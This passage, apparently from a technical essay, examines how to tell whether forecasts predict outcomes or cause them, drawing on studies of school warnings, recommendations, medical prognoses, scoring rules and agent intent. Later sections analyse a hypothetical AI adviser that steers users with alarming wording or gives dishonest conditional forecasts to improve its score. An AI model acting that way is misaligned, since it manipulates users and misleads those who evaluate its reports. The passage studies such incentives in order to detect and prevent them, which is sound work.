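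Both problems are smaller if everyone first gets the same advice and the nudge is something mundane, such as a working link to a form. The link is unlikely to reassure anyone about their career, and few people would refuse a course because they were sent the link. The experiment then measures the effect of taking the course, but not the effect of hearing the recommendation. Measuring the latter still requires withholding the recommendation from some users or changing what they hear.

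### What followers and non-followers can still show

Uptake, the share of users who follow the advice, limits how much following it can have changed the overall outcome. If only 5% of users take a recommended course, taking it can't have changed the overall share who keep their jobs by more than 5 percentage points. But uptake also needs a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 75.6% of people whom a chatbot had given personal advice later said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of people who had only discussed their hobbies with one.

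A dose pattern, in which people who follow more of the advice do better, is weaker evidence that the advice works than it looks, because selection can produce the same pattern. Organised people complete more of any course, and healthy patients take more of their pills. The shape of the pattern may still be informative. Suppose a course has ten modules, and only the seventh teaches the software that an employer is about to adopt. If the course works for that reason, people who finished seven modules should be much more likely to keep their jobs than people who stopped after six. A steady rise from the first module onwards would look more like selection. Measuring the effect of dose properly would require randomising how many modules each person is offered.

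Comparing followers and non-followers on a negative control, an outcome that the advice could not have affected, can also reveal selection bias. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites research in which people who took their medicine more reliably also had fewer car and workplace accidents. A heart drug doesn't make anyone a safer driver, so careful people were probably more likely to take their pills. For the weekly work plan, the developer could check whether users had filed their tax returns on time the year before they met the assistant. If followers had filed on time much more often than non-followers, part of the 30-point gap in keeping jobs is probably due to selection too.

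The developer can't subtract one gap from the other, because being organised may matter more for tax returns than for keeping a job. The two groups may still differ even if the developer finds no gap, since a trait may affect one outcome and not another. Among women taking a placebo in one study, those who took less than 80% of their pills were twice as likely to break a hip over any given period and 1.56 times as likely to die. Other studies found no link between how reliably people took their pills and fractures of the wrist or spine, so an analyst who had checked only wrists might have concluded that the two groups were alike.

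## Evidence from records when nothing was randomised

Many advisers work for years before anyone asks how much they influence people. By then it is too late to seal past forecasts or choose them by coin toss, and comparing followers with non-followers is subject to selection bias. But the records sometimes contain circumstances that happen to approximate part of an experiment, such as a cutoff, a sudden influx of people, or a hospital where nobody acted on the prognosis.

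### When a log cannot show influence

Suppose a career assistant scores each user from 0 to 1 on how settled she seems at work, then tells her that her chance of staying in her job is equal to her score. Suppose also that the share of users with score x who stay is 0.2 + 0.6x. This could be because settled people tend to stay and the forecast has no influence, or because the score is worthless as a predictor and hearing a higher forecast makes users more likely to stay. Every user who scored 0.7 heard "70%", so we can't learn from the log what such users would have done after hearing "40%", even if the log includes many of them.

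Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the general problem. They write X for a person's features, Ŷ for the prediction about her and Y for the outcome. They want to know:

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome among people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" distinguishes it from the average outcome among people who happened to receive that prediction. Comparing two values of ŷ gives a message gap, as in experiments that change what people are told, but it doesn't give the influence effect unless the records also include people who received no prediction.

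Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the prediction is a fixed function of the features and has any effect on the outcome, the log cannot determine this quantity. To show how estimates fail in this case, they used census records to simulate outcomes that depended partly on people's features and partly on a linear model's predictions. They then trained a second model on both the features and the predictions. This model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions. When the simulation switched to a new predictor, the second model made larger errors than a model that ignored predictions.

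### Conditions that make the effect measurable

The simplest solution is some randomness in the predictions. It need not come from an experiment, since a company might add noise to protect privacy. Users with the same features then hear different forecasts, and a difference in their average outcomes is caused by the forecasts. In simulations with 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough to estimate this effect. But if users with a score of 0.7 always hear something between 65% and 75%, the records contain no evidence of how they would respond to "20%".

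Language assistants usually generate their words partly at random, so when two users ask the same question, one may get a cheerful answer and the other a gloomy one. A developer could use this variation to measure influence. The log would need to contain the assistant's full input before each answer, because a gloomy answer may also be a response to something the user said.

An analyst can also detect a forecast's influence when the forecast is more complicated than the pattern it predicts, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call overparameterisation. Suppose users' own tendency to stay rises in a straight line with their score, x, but the assistant's forecast is x². If the share who stay is 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.3x², the squared term must come from the forecast, so each extra point of forecast adds 0.3 points to the share who stay. This works only if the analyst is right about the straight line.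 If users' own tendency followed that curve, the records would look the same and the forecast might have no influence.

Finally, the assistant may give only a few forecasts, such as "stay" and "leave". Users' scores vary smoothly but the forecast flips at a cutoff, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the forecast. If the forecast has the same effect on everyone, the jump measures that effect for all users. Otherwise, it measures the effect only for users near the cutoff.

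When any one of these conditions held in the simulations, a model that used the logged predictions could accurately forecast outcomes under a new predictor. But the simulated outcomes satisfied the assumptions, and real users' outcomes may not.

All three methods require a record of what each person was told. Without one, an analyst has only the features and outcomes, and the old predictor has already influenced those outcomes. Suppose each point of forecast moves the outcome by 0.3 points, and a new predictor's forecasts typically differ from the old one's by 20 points. A model trained on the old outcomes will typically be off by an extra 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, and more data won't reduce this error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include past predictions. These may be impossible to reconstruct later if the model or its inputs have changed. Developers of assistants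 should therefore save the exact wording of each answer when it is given and record whether the user saw it.

### A cutoff for warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled students as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and under 70% of high-risk students. The system might have predicted these differences well, or its labels might have contributed to them by discouraging students or their teachers.

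The labels changed at exact cutoffs. The system put a margin of about 3 percentage points on either side of each estimate. It labelled a student high risk if the whole range was below 78.5%, low risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. A student with an estimate of 75.4% was therefore labelled high risk and one with 75.6% moderate risk, although the two were probably very similar otherwise.

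Perdomo and colleagues compared students within 1 percentage point of each cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. For the high-risk cutoff, they fitted this equation:

Y = a + τH + bd + cdH

Y is 1 if the student graduated on time, H is 1 if the label was "high risk", and d is the estimate's distance from the cutoff. The terms with b and c let graduation rates rise or fall with the estimate on each side of the cutoff, so τ measures only the jump there.

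| Change of label | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The high-risk label may have helped students graduate, even though students who had it graduated much less often. If the estimate is right, giving the label to students near the cutoff lowered the chance that a forecast of dropping out would come true by 4.8 points.

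Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Detecting an effect of 4.8 points with 80% probability would take about 7,800 students near the cutoff, roughly four times as many as there were. The analysts could have included students further from the cutoff, but then the students on either side would have been less alike.

Perdomo and colleagues also used Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' approach, checking whether the logged scores helped predict graduation after including all the other features. That test could not rule out zero effect either.

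The cutoff shows only the label's effect on students near it, not the system's effect on students predicted to be almost certain to drop out, or how teachers used the numerical estimates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that schools had no set rules for acting on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what they did. If the true effect was zero, schools might have ignored the labels or given help that didn't work. Students interviewed for The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) were surprised to learn that the system existed, so any influence probably came through school staff.

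The estimates were also consistently too pessimistic. Among White students who graduated at a rate of 80%, the typical estimate was around 35%, and among non-White students with the same graduation rate it was closer to 60%. Successful warnings could produce these gaps between estimated and actual rates by preventing the dropouts they predicted. But if the label's effect of about 5 points is typical of the whole system, warnings would explain only a small part of the gaps.

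An operator can use the same design for any adviser that sends an alert above a fixed cutoff score. The design fails if someone can push selected users over the cutoff, or if the cutoff also triggers something else, such as an automatic pay review.

### A sudden crowd

A shop's recommendations are predictions of what customers will want, and a click counts as a correct prediction. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. She might well have searched for a hat anyway, so counting every click as caused by the recommendation exaggerates its influence.

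Sharma and colleagues looked for products that suddenly drew a crowd while direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed level. They divided the extra clicks on the recommendation by the extra visitors:

Rate of clicks caused by the recommendation = extra clicks ÷ extra visitors

Suppose a book's page usually gets 1,000 visitors a week, 100 of whom click on a recommendation for a second book. After the author appears on television, the page gets 5,000 visitors and 200 clicks. The 4,000 extra visitors produce 100 extra clicks, a rate of 2.5%. If the recommendation has the same effect on ordinary visitors, it causes 25 of the usual 100 clicks, and the other 75 people would have found the second book anyway.

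Sharma and colleagues studied 23 million visits to Amazon product pages by 2.1 million people over nine months. They found more than 4,000 products with suitable surges, and estimated that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would have happened without the recommendations. In the terms used for A and B, at least three quarters of these matches would reflect foresight.

An experiment on a Latin American shopping site randomly hid recommendations from some of 600,000 users and found that recommendations increased page views by 5–9%. On Amazon, about 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations. If recommendations caused a quarter of those visits, they increased total visits by about 8%, which is within the experiment's range. This is only a rough check, because the 30% covers every kind of recommendation on Amazon, while the analysis of surges covered only the "Customers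 who bought this also bought" list.

The main difficulty is that a surge can increase interest in both products. When George Saunders appeared on a talk show to promote one book, some viewers probably became curious about his others. The method removes the obvious cases by requiring direct visits to the second book to stay level. But some newly curious viewers may have clicked on the recommendation instead of searching, and the method would wrongly count those clicks as caused by the recommendation. It would then underestimate the share of clicks that would have happened anyway, which fits the wording "at least 75%".

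The opposite error is also possible. People who arrive because of a television appearance may be less interested in related books than regular visitors are. If they respond less to recommendations, an estimate based on the surge understates how many clicks recommendations normally cause, and the true share of clicks that would have happened anyway could be below 75%. Products that attract sudden crowds may also differ from most products.

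### A price that falls back

When a television presenter recommends a share and its price jumps, the presenter may have known something about the company, or viewers may have caused the jump by buying the share. The later price helps to separate these explanations. It should stay up if the tip contained real information, but fall back if viewers pushed it above what the share was worth, as their buying stops and other investors sell.

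In 2012 the finance researchers Joseph Engelberg, Caroline Sasseville and Jared Williams tested this on *Mad Money*, an American programme in which Jim Cramer recommends shares. Prices jumped overnight after his buy recommendations and fell back over the next few months, most strongly for small companies whose shares were hard to trade. The jump was larger when more high-income households were watching. Audience size doesn't change how much Cramer knows about a company, so the larger jump is further evidence of influence.

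A tip can both reflect information and influence the people who read it. Brad Barber and Douglas Loeffler reported in 1993 that shares tipped by analysts in a *Wall Street Journal* column rose about 4% more than expected in the two days after publication, then lost part of that gain within 25 trading days. The partial reversal suggests buying pressure, though the gain that remained may reflect information that the analysts had.

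Share prices fluctuate so much that a reversal is hard to measure. If a share's return over 25 days typically varies by 10 percentage points either way, detecting an average fall of 2 points takes about 200 independent tips. Bad news might also lower prices after a tip, although this is unlikely to happen systematically across many tips.

A greater problem is that influence doesn't always wear off. A company whose shares rise after a tip might issue new shares at the higher price, use the money to expand, and become more valuable. The tip's influence would then look like foresight. The method suits outcomes that reverse easily, such as moods or spending, but it would miss most of a career assistant's influence, since few people who resign because of a forecast return to their old jobs.

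### A prognosis that nobody acts on

An analyst can also look for places where people don't act on a forecast. Doctors often forecast whether a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will recover. In many hospitals they withdraw life support when they expect no recovery, so the records can't show who would otherwise have recovered, as with Mertens's two imaginary patients.

In 2016, the physician Jonathan Elmer and colleagues estimated the scale of the problem using data from a large North American trial of cardiac arrest treatments. Among patients who died in hospital, about a third had life support withdrawn within three days because doctors expected a poor neurological outcome. The team matched these patients with similar patients whose treatment continued, and estimated that 26% would have survived to leave hospital and 16% would have had a good functional recovery. These estimates could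 be too high, because doctors may have continued treatment for patients with encouraging signs that nobody recorded.

Comparing patients within one hospital leaves this selection in place. A safer approach is to test prognoses where doctors don't withdraw life support from anyone. In 2019 the neurophysiologist Maenia Scarpino and colleagues reported results from Italian intensive care units that followed this practice. They used brain scans and electrical tests of brain activity within the first day to forecast recovery. No patient with the most severe results on these tests had a good outcome, even though treatment continued. The tests therefore showed foresight, since withdrawal of life support could not have caused these outcomes.

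Even if none of 100 patients with a given test result recovers, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 3%. The prognosis may also influence care when nobody withdraws life support. For instance, doctors who expect a patient to die may be slower to treat an infection. Hospitals that always continue treatment may also have different patients or standards of care from hospitals that don't.

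A technical fault could give an assistant's developer similar evidence. Suppose B generates forecasts as usual for a week, but an error prevents users from seeing them. Those forecasts are in effect sealed, so their match rate estimates B's foresight. They are much better evidence than forecasts that users chose not to open, which would bring back selection bias. But a single week may be unusual for other reasons, and users who noticed the fault may have asked another assistant.

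### Before and after launch

Hospitals often check a predictive model by measuring its accuracy again after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check while harming patients.

Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone near the end of life and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they get a bad forecast and no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who would not.

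The usual accuracy measure here is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With only two possible forecasts, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show, it has a simple formula:

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who had a good forecast + share of deaths that had a bad forecast)

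The figures below are invented, for 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, survives six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, survives six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors who had a good forecast | 60 of 100 | 60 of 80 |
| Deaths that had a bad forecast | 60 of 100 | 80 of 120 |
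| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although the model has not improved. If the centre reads a good forecast as "will survive" and a bad one as "will die", the share of forecasts that match the outcome also rises, from 60% to 70%. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects.

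A helpful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose that without preventive treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The model's AUC is 0.70. Doctors then treat the high-risk group, and the number of heart attacks in that group falls from 40 to 20. The AUC falls to 0.60, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy might withdraw a model that had helped prevent 20 heart attacks.

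Whether a change in AUC means benefit or harm therefore depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before launch | Treated after launch | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
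| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that nothing else affects their outcomes. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. A new drug or a bad flu season could change the AUC just as the model launches. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model may have done harm, and prefer a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to the model.

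Checking calibration would have revealed the change at the cancer centre. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving, which was right before launch, but only 20% survived afterwards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after launch, doctors either treated everyone as before or changed treatment only where it made no difference, so using the model had no effect on outcomes in either group. They conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment.

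Assistants A and B could both be perfectly calibrated because the test covered only forecasts that users had seen. The theorem compares outcomes with and without the model, so it uses information about M(0). It also requires the model to stay the same. If the cancer centre retrains its model after launch, the new version will forecast a 20% chance for patients with fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated again. Those patients will still go without useful treatment. With more than two groups, benefits to some patients could also offset harm to others who had the same forecast.

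### Teachers' expectations

Researchers have debated this question longest in the case of teachers' expectations. Pupils whose teachers expect them to do well usually do. This may be because teachers judge pupils accurately, because the expectations lead pupils to do better, or both.

*Pygmalion in the Classroom*, published in 1968 by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson, described an experiment at a Californian primary school. They told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils as likely to make rapid progress, but had chosen those pupils at random. After a year, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 8.4 for the others. The difference was about 15 points in the first grade and 10 in the second, but there was no clear effect in the older grades.

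The results became famous, and critics attacked them almost at once. The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that the IQ test was unsuitable for the youngest children and had given some of them absurdly low scores at the start. This was a serious objection because the youngest children showed the largest effect. Rosenthal defended the finding, and in 1978 he and the statistician Donald Rubin reviewed 345 experiments on interpersonal expectations. They concluded that one person's expectations influence another's behaviour, although only some of the experiments took place in schools.

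In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush reviewed 18 experiments on teachers' expectations and pupils' IQ. False information about pupils had an effect mainly when teachers had known them for two weeks or less, which explains some of the disagreement between the experiments. Teachers who already knew their pupils had less reason to believe the information.

These experiments show that false expectations can affect pupils. They can't show how much of the ordinary link between expectations and achievement is influence, because teachers' real expectations are based on what they know about their pupils. To estimate that, researchers including the psychologist Lee Jussim followed ordinary classes and divided the correlation in two:

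Correlation between expectation and later achievement = self-fulfilling part + accurate part

The self-fulfilling part of the correlation between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement is what remains after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades, test scores and motivation, and the rest is accuracy. If the correlation is 0.60 and 0.15 remains after adjustment, a quarter of it is self-fulfilment and three quarters is accuracy. In 1992 Jussim and Jacquelynne Eccles applied this approach to about 1,700 sixth-grade maths pupils and found that teachers' expectations came true mainly because they were accurate.

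Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research in 2005 and reached a similar conclusion. They put the typical self-fulfilling effect at about 0.1 to 0.2 and found it was more likely to fade than to build up. But they thought effects could be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups. They also thought it was still unclear whether expectations affected intelligence or did more harm than good overall.

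The two sides disagree partly about what counts as small. Rosenthal argued that even modest correlations can matter in practice. A correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to a success rate of 60% among pupils expected to do well and 40% among pupils expected to do poorly. If half of all pupils would succeed without any influence, that 20-point gap means a net change for only 10 pupils in every 100. An average effect of that size could also hide a much larger effect on a few children.

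The estimated split between accuracy and self-fulfilment can be wrong in either direction. If a teacher notices that a pupil has started working harder before her grades improve, and the records don't show the extra effort, the analysis counts the teacher's foresight as influence. The opposite error occurs if earlier expectations had already affected the grades used for adjustment. Suppose a teacher forms a low opinion of a pupil in September, gives her easier work, and records a poor grade in December. An analyst who adjusts for the December grade will count some of the teacher's influence as accuracy. Using grades from before the teacher and pupil met avoids this, but leaves out more of what the teacher later learned about her.

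## Testing whether the adviser aims at influence

An AI adviser may influence users without aiming to, just as a teacher who expects little of a pupil may hold her back without meaning to. Assistant B's forecasts raise its match rate by 18 points. B may be steering users, choosing words that unsettle them because this makes its forecasts come true, or it may just write in an unsettling way. Both would produce the same influence effect.

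To tell them apart, an experimenter has to experiment on the adviser, keeping the facts about the user the same while varying whether influence is possible or whether it is rewarded. She might tell B that the user will open its message only after payroll has recorded the outcome, or that this forecast won't count towards its reward. Suppose B uses alarming language in 40% of messages when the user can still act and the forecast counts, but in 10% when the user can't act or the forecast doesn't count. Steering would produce this pattern, while an adviser that was alarming by nature would be equally alarming in every condition. By the formula used earlier for sealed advice, detecting this difference takes only about 29 messages per condition, and no real user has to read them.

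This test can miss steering that has become a habit. If training rewarded alarming language because it made forecasts come true, B may now use it everywhere, even where it has no effect. This is still steering, since B developed the habit only because influence raised its reward. To detect it, the experimenter has to train advisers with different rewards and compare them.

### If the outcome were already assured

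*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

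In symbols, let π be the agent's actual behaviour, π′ an alternative, and U its reward. The agent intends the outcomes Y if, for some π′:

average U under π ≤ average U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π

Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. Otherwise, we could add Alice's car to the insurance money and count both as intended.

Suppose B earns 1 point per match and loses 0.05 points on average when it uses firm wording, because some users complain. Firm wording produces a match 80% of the time and mild wording 70%, so B earns 0.75 with firm wording and 0.70 with mild. If mild wording produced the same matches as firm wording, it would earn 0.80 and B would have no reason to be firm. B therefore intends the extra matches. If mild wording attracted the same complaints as firm wording, it would earn 0.65 and B would still choose firm wording, so the complaints are a side effect.

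We rarely know what an AI system is trying to maximise, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on observing its behaviour. The experimenter arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. The two versions agree if the system always chooses the best action for its objective and changes its behaviour only when the change serves that objective better.

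They apply this test to an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it wasn't aiming for the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course. The two agents could have scored the same on the original levels.

The test also works on conversations. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it responded to a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when she mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend her to say "apple".

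Another example from the same paper shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that she already knew how to make it. The extra sentence is more likely to have alerted GPT-4 to the text's subject than to have removed its reason for translating. A naive reading of the test would still imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach her. Telling B that a user has already resigned could likewise change B's tone for reasons unrelated to its reward. Delaying the message is a cleaner change because the user's situation stays the same.

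A diagram can sometimes show in advance which outcomes an adviser might have a reason to control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with arrows from each cause to its effects. An adviser can have an "instrumental control incentive" over something only if a chain of arrows runs from the adviser's decision through that thing to the adviser's reward. If a system that recommends posts is rewarded for clicks, one such chain runs from the posts through the user's opinions to her clicks, so the system may gain by changing her opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions, so that changing them would earn it nothing.

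This works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. If its training data include people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, the incentive can return. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or whether a particular system has learned to act on it.

### When the best-scoring forecast is not honest

Forecasters who give probabilities usually receive a score instead of a fixed sum per match. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe, and strictly proper if any such report lowers it. The Brier score, which is strictly proper, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But the guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasts don't affect events.

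Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They write f(p) for the probability that the forecaster expects once she has announced p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that she still believes it after announcing it. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a better expected score when each forecast's effect on the outcome is taken into account.

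These can be very different. Take the earlier example of the consultant, where f(p) = 0.30 + 0.5p gives the share of staff who stay, and treat it as one employee's chance of staying. If q stands for f(p), the expected Brier penalty is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is how unpredictable the outcome remains.

| Forecast | Belief after announcing it | Error term | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
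|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 0.001 | 0.244 | 0.245 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The only honest forecast is 60%, but the best-scoring forecast is 100%, even though the forecaster believes that the employee's chance of staying would then be 80%. Exaggerating makes her forecast less accurate but the employee more predictable, and the second effect on her score is larger. She would exaggerate less if she had less influence. If f(p) were 0.48 + 0.2p, the only honest forecast would still be 60%, but the best-scoring forecast would be about 63%.

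Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated forecasts about five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated ways for a forecast to influence those outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

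For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close to honest.

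An honest forecaster can still steer people when several different forecasts would each come true if announced, as with Heitzig's founder. The special rule still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or lowest of them. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts bank runs. It might announce a 90% chance of a run even though announcing 10% would be equally accurate and much better for the bank.

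Training can avoid this preference by treating past outcomes as fixed and correcting each forecast towards them. In the employee example, a forecast of 55% leads to a 57.5% chance of staying, so the next forecast is 57.5%. The one after that is 58.75%, and the forecasts continue towards 60%. Each correction only reduces the error. The forecaster influences the employee throughout, but never chooses a forecast for its influence. If there were several fixed points, the first forecast would affect which one it reached.

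These examples also show that a change in the forecast is not enough to prove steering. Suppose the employee has a 55% chance of staying if she hears no forecast. An honest adviser would write 55% in a sealed forecast that nobody reads, and 60% in one the employee will read. An adviser aiming for the best score would write 55% and 100%. Both change their forecasts when influence is possible, so the experimenter must also compare the published forecasts with what happens. An overconfident adviser might also publish 100%, but its sealed forecasts would probably be overconfident too.

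### Forecasts for each option

An adviser can avoid influencing the outcome it forecasts by giving a separate forecast for each action people might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right for such a patient, because a forecast of 70% or less leads to no extra care and a 90% risk, while a higher forecast leads to extra care and a 20% risk. The adviser gets the best Brier score by announcing exactly 70%, so the patient doesn't get the care that would probably save her.

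A conditional forecast would be "90% without extra care, 20% with it", and both parts are correct whatever the doctors do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls such a target "forecast-invariant", because the forecast has no further effect on the outcome once we know which option people chose. This holds only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that choice. It would fail for a career assistant if hearing "you will keep your job if you take the course" also made users work harder on the course.

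Conditional forecasts create another opportunity for dishonesty, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the options that people didn't choose. If the adviser honestly says that the patient's risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the doctors give the care and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely says that the risk with extra care is 91%, the doctors withhold it. The adviser's forecast of 90% is then correct, and its expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The lie raises the patient's risk of death by 70 percentage points, and the records contain no evidence of it.

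Choosing at random can expose it. Suppose the doctors choose the option that looks better 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The lie about extra care now sometimes costs the adviser 0.71² + 0.16 = 0.664. But this happens so rarely that lying still pays, with an average penalty of 0.147 compared with 0.153 for honesty. The evaluator also has to divide each penalty by the probability of the option that the doctors chose, which cancels the adviser's influence on how often each forecast counts:

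Average penalty = 0.9 × (penalty for likely option ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (penalty for unlikely option ÷ 0.1)

This is the sum of the two penalties. Honesty now brings a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the lie brings 0.664 + 0.09 = 0.754, so the adviser does best to be honest about both options, whichever one it would prefer the doctors to choose.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed this weighting in 2011. It requires the doctors to take every option sometimes, including terrible ones, and to know the probability of each. Lowering the chance of the worse option to 1 in 1,000 would spare most patients but multiply the rare penalties by 1,000. The adviser's score would then depend mainly on the few patients who got the worse option, and the adviser would need a lot of data to learn from them.

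Boeken and colleagues prove that an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee honesty even when forecasts are conditional, because people may respond to forecasts in ways that reward lying. One of their two remedies works if people always choose the option that the forecasts make look best. The adviser can then receive a reward equal to how well things turn out for those people, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse option worth recommending. If survival is worth 1 point, extra care adds 0.7 points on average, so the maximum bonus must be below 0.7. This limit is easy to set for survival but much harder for careers, where somebody would first have to decide how to value pay against free time.

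Their other remedy removes the reward for making outcomes predictable. The evaluator penalises only the error term in the Brier score, estimating it from n people who received the same forecast and chose the same option:

Penalty = (observed share − forecast)² − observed share × (1 − observed share) ÷ (n − 1)

The last term corrects for chance variation in a small group. If the forecast was 60% and 35 of 50 people stayed, the penalty would be 0.01 − 0.21 ÷ 49, or about 0.006. Under this rule, the forecaster who announced 100% would expect a penalty of 0.04 and the one who announced 60% would expect none, so forecasters no longer gain by exaggerating.

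The method still cannot check forecasts about options that nobody chooses. If no patient chooses extra care, an adviser that lies about it but is right about patients who go without it has an expected penalty of zero, the same as an honest adviser. The adviser therefore has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. The method also needs several comparable people to receive the same forecast, which may be rare for an assistant that tailors its advice to each user.

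### Small learners with a hidden incentive

These results are about ideal forecasters that find the best possible strategy. Whether a real learner finds it may depend on how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests in which a learner could improve its score either by predicting better or by making its future task easier. They distinguish incentives that are only present from "revealed" ones, which the learner could discover with enough training, and ask whether the learner pursues a revealed incentive.

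In their supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, and loses points equal to its squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. The higher prediction loses at least 0.25 more points on average now but reduces losses later, so a learner that makes it gives up accuracy to control what it will have to predict.

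Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the present round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximize only their score in the present round, so they should defect.

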